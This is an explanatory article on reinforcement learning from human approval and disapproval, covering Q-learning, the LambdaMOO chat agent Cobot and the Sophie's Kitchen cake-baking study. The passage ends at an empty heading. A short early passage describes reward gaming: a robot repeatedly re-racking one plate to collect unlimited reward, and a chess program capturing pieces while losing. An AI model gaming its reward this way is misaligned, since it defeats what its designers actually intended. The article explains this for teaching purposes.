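# Reinforcement learning from a person's approval and disapproval alone, with non-expert teachers

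## How a learning machine can take its reward from a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives as it acts. In most applications the designers write a rule that computes this number, for example one point for winning a game and a deduction for a collision. From about 2001 several research groups replaced that rule with a person, who watched a software agent or a robot at work and signalled approval or disapproval. The learning algorithm received each signal as a positive or negative number. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, list the settings in which this had succeeded by then: standard test problems such as balancing a pole, the video game Tetris, a simulated cooking task, a text-based online community, and both simulated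 and physical robots. Most of this work was done in the hope that people with no training in programming could teach machines what they wanted.

### The basic machinery

A household robot might have to move a dirty plate from the table to the dishwasher. Its *state* at any moment is everything about the situation that its program can use, such as where the robot is, whether its gripper holds a plate and whether the dishwasher door is open. In each state it can take one of several *actions*, such as gripping, driving forward or letting go, and its *policy* is its rule for choosing among them. Often the policy is a set of probabilities, so the robot sometimes tries an action that has not looked best so far. Nobody tells the robot which action is right, so without such experiments it might never find a better one.

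The machine receives a reward after each action. The designers might set it at +1 when the plate is in the rack, −1 when the plate breaks and 0 otherwise. This is a *programmed reward*, because a rule written in advance computes it. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the rewards together form a Markov decision process, or MDP.

The learner's objective is to maximise its *return*, the sum of present and future reward with later reward counted less. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), fixes how much less. It is a number from 0 to 1, and the algorithm multiplies a reward by it once for every step that the reward lies in the future:

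return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the robot must pick up the plate, carry it, and put it in the rack, and only the last of these three steps earns a reward of 1. With γ at 0.75, the return of picking up the plate is 0 + 0 + 0.75² × 1, or about 0.56. With γ at 0, the return is 0, the same as for standing still, so the robot has no reason to touch the plate. A learner with a discount factor at or near 0 is called *myopic* because only immediate reward counts for it. Designers who program the reward rarely set γ below 0.9, whereas Knox and Stone found values from 0 to 0.99 in systems that learn from people.

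Researchers call a task *episodic* if it ends and then starts afresh, as when the job is to put one plate in the rack and then begin again with the next. They call a task with no such end, like keeping a kitchen tidy all year, *continuing*. This distinction matters for the later cases.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the standard ways to learn a policy. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The entry is its current estimate of the return that follows from taking that action there. After each step it corrects the entry for the action just taken:

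Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in that state. The first two terms in the brackets add up to a new estimate of the return, partly observed and partly predicted. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the algorithm corrects in each update.

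Now a person supplies r. The robot has just picked up the plate. Its old estimate for that action is 0, the best estimate in the new state is 0.4, α is 0.3 and γ is 0.75. So the prediction term is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, whatever the person does.

| The person's signal | r | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | +1 | 0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.3 − 0) | 0.39 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 + 0.3 × (0 + 0.3 − 0) | 0.09 |
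| Disapproval | −1 | 0 + 0.3 × (−1 + 0.3 − 0) | −0.21 |

Silence slightly raises the estimate for an action, even when the person withholds approval to say "no", because the update counts the robot's prediction of future reward as well as the person's response. The prediction can even outweigh disapproval. If the best estimate in the new state were 2 instead of 0.4, disapproval would raise the action's estimate from 0 to 0.15. A myopic learner, with γ at 0, ignores future reward, so approval, silence and disapproval move the estimate to 0.3, 0 and −0.3.

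The table provably converges on the highest return that any policy can achieve if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks in a suitable way. The proofs also require the reward for a given action in a given state to follow a fixed rule, or at least to have a fixed average.

*Actor-critic* methods combine an actor, which holds the policy and chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts the return from each state. After each step, the method adds the reward received to the return the critic predicts from the new state, and compares the sum with the critic's earlier prediction. The actor raises the probability of the action it took if the sum is higher, and lowers it if the sum is lower. The critic uses the same difference to improve its next prediction. This suits a robot arm whose joints can turn at any speed, because the actor can adjust a speed directly without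 comparing table entries for every possible speed.

### Putting a person in place of the reward rule

Researchers who work with human reward remove the designers' rule from this framework and keep the rest. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, write the result as MDP\R, a Markov decision process without the reward function R. The trainer alone then determines which policy is best, and can teach any behaviour that the learner can represent.

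*Human reward* is a number that the learner receives when a person, the *trainer*, signals approval (positive) or disapproval (negative). The trainer may press a button, click a mouse, say a word or make a gesture, and software converts the signal into a timestamped number. Trainers need only think of the signal as praise or scolding. Terms vary between research groups. Knox and Stone use "interactive shaping", after a term from animal training, and Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, use "learning from critique".

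Chernova and Thomaz also give the most practical reason for wanting this. Homes differ in their layout, in where things belong and in their rules, and no manufacturer can program all of that in advance. In one of their examples, a knife with a red handle must stay out of the dishwasher because it would rust. The owner knows the rule but probably cannot write code. She can, however, press a button whenever the robot carries that knife towards the rack.

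Even people who can program often find it hard to turn a goal into a formula for reward. A learner maximises whatever the formula rewards, which may include behaviour its designers did not intend. If a robot gets +1 for every plate it places in the rack, it can collect unlimited reward by repeatedly taking one plate out and putting it back. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture many and lose the game. In practice, designers write a formula, watch how the learner behaves, and revise the formula. They are already judging the learner's behaviour, and human reward gives those judgements directly to the learner.

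One drawback of this approach is that only the trainer knows the goal. Knox and Stone describe a trainer who wants a robot to come to her and rewards every movement that serves that purpose, but the robot receives only the rewards. Researchers therefore have to measure *task performance*, how well the learner does what the trainer wanted, separately from the reward it collects. Knox and Stone report many learners that did well on reward but poorly on the task.

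Another motive was speed. In the plate example, a trainer can approve of picking up the plate the first time the robot does it. Q-learning with the programmed reward takes longer to credit that step. Suppose it starts from a table of zeros, with α at 0.3 and γ at 0.75, and the robot happens to do everything right. The first run raises the estimate for the last step, racking the plate, to 0.3. The second run raises the estimate for carrying the plate to about 0.07, and only the third raises the estimate for picking it up, to about 0.015. Real tasks have far more steps, and an untrained robot seldom does everything right. Knox, Fasel and Stone say that learners starting from scratch need hundreds to hundreds of thousands of trials, and point out that a robotic car cannot make a thousand attempts at a mountain road.

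Several related methods also use a person's judgement. In learning from demonstration, the person performs the task or steers the robot through it, and the learner copies the recorded actions. In learning from comparisons, the person sees two behaviours and picks the better one, which ranks them without scoring either. In mixed systems, the learner maximises a combination of the trainer's numerical feedback and a programmed reward.

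Approval is easier to give than a demonstration. Some robots have too many joints for anyone to steer by hand, and some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, need an expert at the controls, but a bystander can still see that a flight is going badly. Knox and Stone speculate that giving reward also takes less mental effort than demonstrating. However, approval and disapproval carry less information than a demonstration, because a disapproving −1 rules out one action without showing which action is right.

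### What the method assumes about the trainer

A standard algorithm processes a reward the same way whether it came from a person or a formula. Anyone who feeds human reward into Q-learning unchanged is therefore assuming that the person gives reward as a formula would, which is doubtful in at least four respects.

The trainer has to be consistent, because Q-learning in effect averages the rewards that an action has earned in a state, and the average means little if the trainer's standard changes. Chernova and Thomaz list inconsistent input as one of the special difficulties of learning from people. Knox, Fasel and Stone observed informally that trainers seldom have one exact policy in mind. They accept a range of behaviour as good enough, and the range may widen when they get bored or narrow as the learner improves, so a trainer can approve of an action early in a session and disapprove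 of the same action later.

A person also can't supply a reward at every step for as long as the program runs, as a formula does. At ten actions a second, ten thousand steps take about 17 minutes, and no one can judge actions at that rate for even one minute. Most steps will therefore get no feedback, which the algorithm treats as a reward of 0. It can't distinguish a trainer who thought the action was neither good nor bad from one who wasn't watching.

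Third, the reward must come promptly, because the update credits it to the action just taken. People need time to see what happened and respond. If that takes half a second and the robot acts ten times a second, the approval is credited to an action five steps after the one the person meant to reward. A robot that pauses after each action mostly avoids this problem, but training takes longer.

Finally, the trainer has to judge only past actions, because the update changes only the estimate for something the robot has already done. But a trainer who sees the robot hesitating in front of the dishwasher may press the approval button to mean "yes, go on, in there". The algorithm will record this *guidance*, a message about what to do next, as praise for hesitating. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, noticed that earlier projects had assumed that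 human reward was compatible with the reward the algorithms are designed for. To check this, they watched untrained people teach a simulated robot.

### Two tests for every case

Published accounts often describe a system as trained by people when people supplied only part of the reward, or when those people had built the system. It therefore helps to ask whether all of the reward came from people, and whether those people had built the system.

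A learner trained by a person may also receive programmed reward. Knox, Fasel and Stone point out that the learner in one well-known virtual kitchen maximised the sum of the trainer's reward and a reward from the environment. When such a learner succeeds, the programmed reward may account for much of the success, and finding out how much requires a comparison with that reward switched off. Even a small addition, such as a fixed deduction for every step, is programmed reward. So is the approval of a simulated trainer, a program that gives approval by rule so that an experiment can run thousands of times, however closely it imitates a person.

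Chernova and Thomaz use "non-expert" for people who know the task well but are not experts in robotics, such as a cook teaching a kitchen robot. The stricter sense, which is the one that matters for the original hope, is a person without training in programming or machine learning. This excludes students recruited from a computer science department and, most clearly, the researchers themselves. A researcher who trains her own system knows how long it waits for a signal and how silence affects its estimates, so she can time her approval accordingly. Her success shows that the algorithm can learn from a person, but someone without her knowledge may be unable to train it with the same button.

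## Cobot: a chat agent rewarded and punished by its fellow users

Between May and October 2000, members of an online community called LambdaMOO trained a chat program, Cobot, by rewarding and punishing what it said. They had not built it, and they were its only source of reward. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Cobot as the first software agent to learn from both reward and punishment by people.

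Cobot had no set task. Users could reward whatever they enjoyed, and as many as twenty people with different tastes might be in the room together. Its developers, a group at AT&T Labs that included Charles Isbell and Christian Shelton, therefore had to decide what Cobot should do when users disagreed. They also needed a way to tell whether it had learned anything, because the users' reactions were the only measure of its performance.

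### LambdaMOO and its resident program

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, in 1990 at the research centre Xerox PARC. It is laid out as a mansion, and each room is a chat channel for the people in it. Users type what their characters do as well as what they say. For example, a user who types "comfort buster" shows everyone in the room that they are comforting the user Buster. LambdaMOO users call such commands verbs, and they can program new verbs, rooms and objects themselves.

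In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2002) describe these users as "generally curious and technically savvy". The users were outsiders to the project, but regulars of a virtual world programmed by its own members are a poor sample of the general public. The Cobot papers do not report how many of the trainers could write code. The experiment therefore only partly meets the criterion of lay trainers, though it fully meets that of human reward.

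Cobot joined LambdaMOO in September 1999, well before it could learn from reward. It logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public room where something happened about every eleven seconds. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes how it recorded who did what to whom and used those records to answer questions, such as which users behaved alike. It also returned hugs and made conversation, partly with sentences from the Unabomber's manifesto and the script of *Planet of the Apes*. Once it could answer questions about people's social lives, the share of events in the room directed at Cobot rose from about 3 to more than 50 per 1,000, over twice the figure for the next most popular character.

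All of this was reactive, in that Cobot spoke only when somebody spoke to it. In May 2000 the developers added remarks that it would make unprompted. They thought hand-written rules for choosing and timing these remarks would be inaccurate and soon out of date, so they had Cobot learn from users' rewards instead. They left the reactive functions running during the experiment because those functions had made Cobot popular.

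### Actions, rewards and state

Cobot chose among nine unprompted actions. One of them was silence, so that it could learn to keep quiet.

| Kind of action | Number | What Cobot did |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 | Nothing until the next choice |
| Topic starter | 4 | Announced that it wanted to discuss sports, or politics, or quoted a sentence from the sports or the political pages of the *Boston Globe* |
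| Roll call | 2 | Took a noun, or a verb phrase, from recent conversation and invited others to join in |
| Social commentary | 1 | Remarked on the mood of the room, for example that it was quiet |
| Introduction | 1 | Introduced two users whom it had never seen interact |

The roll call was a local word game. If someone complained of being tired of Monica Lewinsky, another user might announce "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL", and everyone who felt the same would answer.

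Users trained Cobot with two verbs that the developers had written for the purpose, *reward* and *punish*, which produced a positive and a negative number. Some of LambdaMOO's ordinary verbs, such as hug and spank, also counted as rewards or punishments, but carried less weight. Users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from these actions, so counting them gave the developers more training data without extra effort from anyone.

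The algorithm credited feedback to Cobot's most recent unprompted action. Cobot took 63,123 such actions in the five months, or about one every three and a half minutes if it ran around the clock. At that pace the delay in human reactions hardly matters, because a user could read a remark and reward Cobot before it acted again. The algorithm also passed part of the credit back to earlier actions, reduced by a discount factor. Isbell told Knox and Stone that this factor was 0.7.

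Cobot's description of the current state was different for every user. It contained:

- how active the user was, how much others were addressing the user, and how many of the people present were the user's regular companions;
- how often people had lately used each of eight groups of verbs, one of which contained *grin* and *smile*;
- how fast events were coming from the users present and from Cobot itself;
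- which room Cobot was in;
- whether there had been recent roll calls, and whether Cobot had already used the phrase it had saved for its next one;
- a constant that always equalled 1 while the user was present.

Nothing in this list represents the topic of conversation, so a user who liked political remarks only during political arguments could not teach Cobot that condition, except to the extent that such arguments changed the pace or mood of the room.

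### How a reward changed Cobot's behaviour

A table like the one in Q-learning needs a row for every state, and several of these features can take any value on a continuous scale. Isbell and colleagues therefore stored each policy as a set of weights. Every feature had nine weights, one for each action. To choose an action, Cobot multiplied each feature by its weight for that action and added up the results:

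score(a) = w₁(a) f₁ + w₂(a) f₂ + …

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the features, and w₁(a), w₂(a) and so on are their weights for action a. A positive weight makes the action more likely when the feature is high, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The Cobot papers leave out the formula that turned these scores into probabilities. The usual one is the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

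P(a) = e^score(a) / Σ e^score(b)

The sum runs over all nine actions b. All weights began at 0, which gives each action the same probability, 1/9 or 0.11.

The weights can represent a user whose preferences change with circumstances. In an invented example, a user's constant feature has a weight of 2 for one kind of roll call, and all other weights are 0. The probability of that roll call is then e² / (e² + 8), or 0.48. Now suppose another feature, with a weight of −2 for the same action, equals 1 whenever somebody else has just held a roll call. After someone else's roll call, the two weights cancel and the probability drops to 0.11.

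Cobot learned the weights with a variant of a *policy-gradient* algorithm that Richard Sutton and others had published in 1999. Such an algorithm changes the weights of the policy directly, in whatever direction increases the expected return. In the simplest version, which ignores future reward, a reward r for action a changes the weights of each feature f as follows:

- for the action taken: w(a) ← w(a) + α r (1 − P(a)) f
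- for every other action b: w(b) ← w(b) − α r P(b) f

With α at 0.5 and only the constant feature switched on, a new user's first reward of +1 raises the weight for the action taken by 0.44 and lowers the other eight by 0.06 each. This increases the action's probability from 0.11 to 0.17, while a punishment of −1 would have reduced it to 0.07. A reward of 0 changes nothing in this version, which is convenient when most actions draw no response.

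### Trainers who disagree

If one user rewards a roll call and another punishes it, a learner that adds the two signals gets 0, the same as if nobody had given feedback. Cobot's developers avoided this by having it learn a separate policy for each user, from that user's feedback alone, and combine the policies of whoever was present.

They had three reasons. People's tastes plainly differed, and a single learner would have had to learn from scratch that it mattered who was present. It would also have needed features to represent which of some 250 people were present, and Cobot received feedback on fewer than 700 actions a month. Learning had to be quick, because users who saw no effect from their training would soon give up. Finally, the developers expected a few enthusiasts to give far more feedback than everyone else, and did not want them to determine how Cobot behaved towards the whole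 room.

The Cobot papers refer readers to Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000) for the method of combining feedback from different people. Shelton's example is a home entertainment system on which every resident has a dial for giving feedback. One resident may habitually turn the dial twice as far as another, but that should not give them twice the influence over what is on television. Shelton gives everyone present equal influence, because people's influence can be compared even though the numbers they give cannot.

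This simplified example of the effect uses invented numbers. Cobot has only three actions and two users, Ana and Ben. Ana has given 90 rewards and punishments, and Ben has given 10.

| Action | Ana's policy | Ben's policy | Equal say | Weighted by amount of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll call | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Social commentary | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Silence | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

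When Ana and Ben have an equal say, the chance of a roll call is (0.80 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.45. If their influence were proportional to how much feedback they gave, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.73, and Ben would sit through roll calls most of the time because Ana gives more feedback. When Ana leaves the room, Cobot goes back to Ben's policy at once, without relearning.

Shelton goes beyond this average by giving each user a vote to distribute over the actions. The algorithm casts each vote so that the final mixture comes as close as possible to the policy that user prefers. Ben's vote already produces more commentary and silence than Ana wants, so the algorithm puts her whole vote on roll calls. That produces more roll calls than Ben wants, so his whole vote goes to the other two actions, one third to commentary and two thirds to silence. The result is 0.50 for roll calls,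 0.17 for commentary and 0.33 for silence. The votes form a Nash equilibrium, since neither user could do better by voting differently.

These tactical votes make sense only against a particular opponent. If Ana left and Ben's vote stayed the same, he would never hear a roll call again, even though he likes one occasionally. Shelton's algorithm therefore stores the users' preferred policies and recalculates the votes whenever somebody arrives or leaves.

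With more than one state, users can also concentrate their influence on the states they care about. The full formula for the probability of action a in state x is

π(x, a) = Σ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σ αₛ(x)

where the sums run over the users s who are present, vₛ(x, a) is the share of a user's vote in state x that goes to action a, and αₛ(x) is the part of the user's total influence spent on that state. (This α has nothing to do with the learning rate.) Each user's αₛ add up to 1 over all states.

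Shelton illustrates the benefit with a simulated corridor that has a one-way door near each end. One source rewards the agent for passing through the left door, and the other rewards it for passing through the right. If the two preferred policies are averaged, the agent steps left and right with equal probability, so it stays near the middle and seldom reaches either door. If the rewards are added together, the agent circles through a single door forever and never receives the other source's reward. Under the voting scheme, most of each source's influence goes to the middle of the corridor, where their preferred directions differ. The agent picks a direction there at random, goes through that door, returns to the middle and picks again.

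It is unclear how much of this Cobot used, because its developers mention only a "mixture" of policies. Shelton's published algorithm also differs from policy gradient, since it estimates people's preferences by fitting a formula to the returns from whole policies. Shelton tested it only in simulation, with programmed rewards. A plain average was probably adequate for Cobot. Unlike going through a door, which takes a series of steps in the same direction, a roll call is complete in itself, so nothing is lost if the next remark suits someone else.

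### What 254 trainers taught it

The developers and a few friendly users first tested the learning version of Cobot in a private room, where they tuned the algorithm and adjusted how often Cobot spoke. This version went public in the Living Room on 10 May 2000, and *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports on the period up to 10 October.

Of the 63,123 unprompted actions, 3,171 (5 per cent) drew a reward or punishment from at least one user. Most of the 254 people who gave feedback soon lost interest. Of these, 218 gave feedback on 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 on 50 or more. Twenty rewards or punishments spread over nine possible actions is about two for each, which helps explain why Cobot's policy stayed close to uniform for the great majority of users. They may also not have had strong preferences in the first place.

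The developers used a policy's *entropy*, −Σ P(a) ln P(a), to measure how far it had moved from uniform. Entropy is 0 when the learner always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. For nine actions, the maximum is ln 9, or about 2.2. The papers highlight two active trainers, whom they call User M and User S.

| Policy | Actions with feedback from the user | Entropy | Preferred action and its probability |
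|---|---|---|---|
| User M | 594 | 0.03 | Roll calls, 0.99 |
| User S | 69 | 1.93 | Social commentary, 0.38 |
| Most users | 20 or fewer | Near 2.2 | None |
| Uniform policy | – | 2.2 | Each action 0.11 |

User M alone responded to nearly a fifth of all the actions that anybody rewarded or punished, which bears out the developers' worry about enthusiasts. Under M's policy, Cobot did almost nothing but hold roll calls. The policy's very low entropy implies that Cobot almost always used the same one of the two kinds of roll call, since an even split would have given an entropy of about 0.7. S's policy was much milder. It made social commentary more than three times as likely as under a uniform policy, but Cobot would still do something else most of the time. S gave feedback on far fewer actions than M, but gave more for each one, a total of about 1.5 points against M's 1.0. Totals above 1 were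 possible because a user could reward the same action repeatedly.

Some trainers' preferences depended on what was going on around them. User O disliked roll calls especially when there had been several already, or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. Isbell and colleagues found this by comparing each feature's nine weights with those of the constant feature, which represent what a user likes regardless of circumstances. If a feature's weights point in a different direction from the constant ones, that feature changes the user's preferences. For User O, the angle between the weights for roll-call history and the constant ones was as much as 40 degrees. The researchers treated angles above 10 degrees as relevant, provided that the weights were not close to zero, and said the patterns matched what they had seen of these users in LambdaMOO. This is suggestive, but they do not estimate how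 large an angle could arise by chance from such sparse feedback.

### Why the reward fell

Researchers normally show that a reinforcement learner has succeeded by plotting its average reward, which should rise over time. Cobot's average reward fell, even for Users M and S, whose preferences it had learned.

The developers' first explanation is that people get bored. Novelty mattered a lot in LambdaMOO, and users often tired of objects they had enjoyed when new. A user who has heard a hundred roll calls may begin to punish Cobot for an action she used to reward. Isbell and colleagues planned to add new actions over time to keep Cobot interesting.

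Their other explanation is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish its occasional mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a user likes 50 of Cobot's first 100 remarks and rewards each of those with +1, so the average reward per remark is 0.5. Some months later she likes 95 remarks out of 100, but she takes this for granted and rewards only 5. The average reward falls to 0.05, even though she likes nearly twice as many remarks.

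The developers plotted both the ordinary total of feedback, in which punishments count against rewards, and the total without signs, which measures the amount of feedback. Both totals fell, so people were giving less feedback of either kind. If users had simply turned against Cobot, punishments would have replaced rewards, and only the ordinary total would have fallen.

It is unclear why users gave less feedback, because satisfied trainers and those who have lost interest both stop pressing the button, and Cobot's logs can't be used to distinguish them. The policies Cobot learned for Users M and S matched their feedback, which suggests that they were satisfied, but M might equally have grown tired of training after giving feedback 594 times. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes a later experiment that supports the idea that people respond to visible mistakes. The experiment's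 designers made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer gave feedback less often, which drew more feedback but reduced the agent's performance. Feedback does not always decline, however, and players who taught a simulated robot in a kitchen game gave more of it as the session went on.

Silence after success is a problem for learning as well as for measurement. If a myopic Q-learner with α at 0.3 treats silence as a reward of 0, its estimate for an action would fall from 1 to 0.7 after one silent step and to 0.34 after three. It would gradually unlearn the right behaviour because its trainer was content and said nothing. One remedy is to interpret silence according to the trainer's habits. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* presents algorithms that do this. Some trainers say nothing when an action is right and others when it is wrong, and a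 learner that interprets the silence correctly can learn considerably faster.

### What the developers measured instead

Average reward was not a useful measure, so the developers made two other comparisons for Users M and S. First, they ranked the nine actions by the average reward the user had given each, and compared this ranking with the probabilities in the learned policy. Then they compared the policy with how Cobot's behaviour when the user was in the room differed from its behaviour overall. Both comparisons showed nearly perfect agreement for User M. Agreement was also strong for User S, although the pattern is less visually obvious. Cobot shifted towards these users' favourite actions when they came in and returned to a more even mixture when they left.

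These comparisons show that irregular feedback from a live chat room, on only one action in twenty, was enough for Cobot to learn a definite policy for a persistent trainer. That policy was evident in Cobot's behaviour even though it was mixed with other people's policies.

These results are weaker evidence that anyone was better off. An algorithm that raises the probability of rewarded actions will produce a policy that resembles the rewards, whether or not those rewards reflected a stable preference. The shift in Cobot's behavior when M was present likewise follows from the rule for mixing policies. The developers had no control group. To find out whether users preferred the trained Cobot, they would have needed a survey or a comparison, such as alternate weeks in which it chose its remarks at random. The two trainers on whom the case mainly rests were also among the most active and opinionated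 of the 254, so their results are weak evidence of what a typical user could achieve.

Isbell and colleagues considered it virtually impossible to replicate experiments on LambdaMOO, whose users were scattered around the world, knew one another, and had already interacted with Cobot for months. In the first paper they called their results "preliminary but compelling". "Preliminary" seems right for the claim that a community can train an agent to its liking. The observation that feedback fell is better supported, because it depends only on the logs, and it is more useful to anyone designing such a system.

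### Misdirected rewards and complaints about spam

Some of the feedback was for actions that Cobot was not learning to choose. Cobot still answered questions and returned hugs through its old, fixed routines, and it did not announce which remarks came from the learning system. Only some users could tell the difference. If Cobot held a roll call and a minute later gave someone a funny answer, a hug for the answer counted as a reward for the roll call.

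The papers do not estimate how common this was, but it could have happened often. If users addressed Cobot as often as they had after it began to offer social statistics, they did so about once between one unprompted action and the next. The ordinary verbs must have caused most of these errors, since people had always used them to respond to Cobot's replies, but their lower weight limited the effect. If the errors fell equally on all actions, they would tend to move a user's policy closer to uniform. Along with the shortage of feedback, they may therefore help explain why Cobot learned so little about most people.

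Cobot made an unprompted remark only every few minutes because LambdaMOO's regulars had little patience with what they called spam, especially from a program. Speaking on its own initiative more often would have brought in more feedback on the right actions and so could have reduced the noise, but the users would not have tolerated it. Cobot also whispered its answers to the person who had asked, unless that person wanted the whole room to hear.

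Some users still complained about spam, and some felt that Cobot had changed the way people behaved in the Living Room. Much of the nuisance came from its older functions, as users competed for places in its published rankings, such as the most hugged, and questioned it publicly. Silence was one of the learning system's nine actions, but it is awkward to teach through approval because people notice a tiresome remark more readily than the absence of one. Isbell and colleagues also let anyone use a *silence* verb to stop Cobot from speaking aloud for a random length of time, and let a group of trusted regulars order it to ignore a particular user.

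## Sophie's Kitchen: game players teach a simulated robot to bake a cake

At the MIT Media Lab, Andrea Thomaz, Guy Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal built a computer game in which players taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Unlike Cobot, Sophie had a set task by which people could judge it. One player at a time trained Sophie by sending positive and negative messages with the mouse. When the player thought Sophie was ready, the experimenter tested whether it could bake the cake alone. Thomaz and colleagues used the game to find out how people reward a learner without being told how the algorithm uses the reward.

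### The game

Sophie stands in the middle of a kitchen, surrounded by a shelf, a table and an oven. All the objects start on the shelf: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray. The bowl can be empty or hold flour, eggs, both, or mixed batter, and the tray can be empty, full of batter or baked. Sophie can hold one object at a time and has four kinds of action:

- go left or right to the next location;
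- pick up an object at its present location;
- put down the object it is holding;
- use the object it is holding on another one, for example the spoon on the bowl, which stirs the contents.

The positions and conditions of the objects produce about 10,000 states, each with two to seven possible actions. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz's doctoral thesis (2006), lists one successful route of 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs or the spoon in the oven, are "disasters". A disaster or a finished cake ends the attempt and puts everything back on the shelf, so the task is episodic.

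The player sent a message by clicking and dragging the mouse. Dragging up drew a green box for approval, and dragging down drew a red one for disapproval. The length of the drag set a number between −1 and 1, which went to Sophie when the player let go. Sophie did not wait for messages, but the animation of each action gave the player a moment to send one. If the player sent several during one action, only the last counted.

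Players could attach a message to an object by starting the drag on it. The instructions told players that this meant "this is what I'm talking about", but the algorithm ignored the object and treated every message as a reward for Sophie's last action. The researchers had added the feature only to learn what players were trying to say.

Sophie learned by plain tabular Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. Sophie picked at random among the actions whose estimated values were within a small margin of the best.

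### Rewards that no player gave

Some of Sophie's reward came from built-in penalties rather than from people. *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an earlier report by Thomaz and Breazeal with the same title as the thesis, lists two. Sophie received −1 for a disaster and −0.04 in every state other than the goal, with the smaller penalty meant to encourage short recipes. The main paper on the first study mentions only the penalty for disasters.

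Sophie probably also received a built-in reward for success. Neither paper nor the thesis includes one in its description of the algorithm. But according to the players' written instructions, which Thomaz reprints in an appendix, Sophie would automatically get a positive message on reaching the goal. The instructions do not give the size of this reward. A research group that later rebuilt the game set it at +1.

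The built-in reward for a finished cake could have helped Sophie learn the last few steps, once Sophie had reached the oven by some other means, but its effect on the first action was far too small to teach Sophie to begin with the bowl. With a discount factor of 0.75, a reward of 1 for the finished cake adds 0.75²⁷, or about 0.0004, to the return of the first of 28 actions, compared with 0.24 five actions before the end. The penalty for disasters was more useful, because it taught Sophie what to avoid even when the player wasn't watching. Sophie must have learned most of the recipe from the players' messages. A run with no trainer would have shown whether this is right, but the experiments compared groups of players only with one another.

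### Eighteen players in the laboratory

The researchers recruited 18 people from the MIT campus by email. Each played for as long as they felt necessary, usually about half an hour, and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie then baked alone.

Thomaz and colleagues' description of the players as untrained is only partly right. On a scale from 1 (no experience with machine learning) to 7 (very experienced), the players rated themselves 3.7 on average, which the researchers call above average. The standard deviation was 2.3, so the group must have included people near both ends of the scale.

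Only one of the 18 players failed to teach Sophie the task. If that count is right, almost all of the novices succeeded along with the experts. It is a little uncertain because a software error interrupted four players on the first day, and some of the analysis covers only the 13 who finished. The 17 successes appear to include the four interrupted sessions. Without them, the count would be 13 out of 14.

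Players sent an average of 0.77 rewards per action, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Cobot had received feedback on one action in twenty. The researchers expected the rate to fall, as it had for Cobot, but it rose over the first three quarters of the session. By the third quarter, many players were sending about one message per action, and some sent more than one, so some of their messages never reached the table.

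In interviews, players said they sent more messages once they realised the messages were helping. Several, who knew nothing about the algorithm, described from watching Sophie how she learned in stages, with sudden large improvements. Q-learning looks this way from outside because a reward changes the estimate for an action in one particular state, and the player sees no effect until Sophie returns to that state, often only after the next restart. Early rewards help a Q-learner more than late ones, but players gave the fewest rewards at the start.

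This result is compatible with the decline that Cobot's developers saw. Sophie's players trained for half an hour, had money at stake, and could stop once they reached a definite goal, whereas Cobot's users had five months in which to lose interest.

### Rewards for the next step

The messages that players attached to objects were the most informative part of the study. The algorithm applies each of these messages to Sophie's last action, so a player using them that way should attach them to the object Sophie has just handled. Eight of the 18 players did so with fewer than half of their object messages.

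Many players said in interviews that they had been pointing out what Sophie should use next or leave alone. Some added that it "didn't seem to work". To check the game's records for such advice, the researchers looked for a situation in which a reward could only be advice. They chose positive messages attached to the bowl or tray while it was empty on the shelf and Sophie was facing it. A player might reward Sophie for returning the flour to the shelf after use, but no sensible recipe involves putting an empty bowl back there. Fifteen of the 18 players sent such messages, and for more than half of the players they made up a substantial share of all messages about the bowl and tray.

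Some of these may have been accidents, since any drag that started on the bowl counted as a message about it. A player might also have been praising Sophie for turning towards the shelf. Neither possibility explains the interviews, in which people described giving advice unprompted. The instructions had called the messages feedback and said that players could not tell Sophie what to do.

Advice of this kind teaches a Q-learner the wrong thing. Suppose Sophie has picked up the eggs too early and has just put them back. The player sends +1 on the bowl, meaning "now take this", but the algorithm credits the reward to putting down the eggs, not to taking the bowl. If the relevant estimates are still 0, and the built-in penalty is added to the player's reward, the new estimate for putting down the eggs is 0.3 × (1 − 0.04), or about 0.29. The next time Sophie picks up the eggs while everything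 else is still on the shelf, it will tend to put them straight back. The estimate for picking them up will also start to rise, because the prediction term passes some of the reward back to that step.

Many players tried object messages early in the session but used them much less by the end. They had noticed that choosing an object made no difference. They may have kept giving advice through ordinary messages, but we couldn't tell this from the records.

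### Why most of the messages were positive

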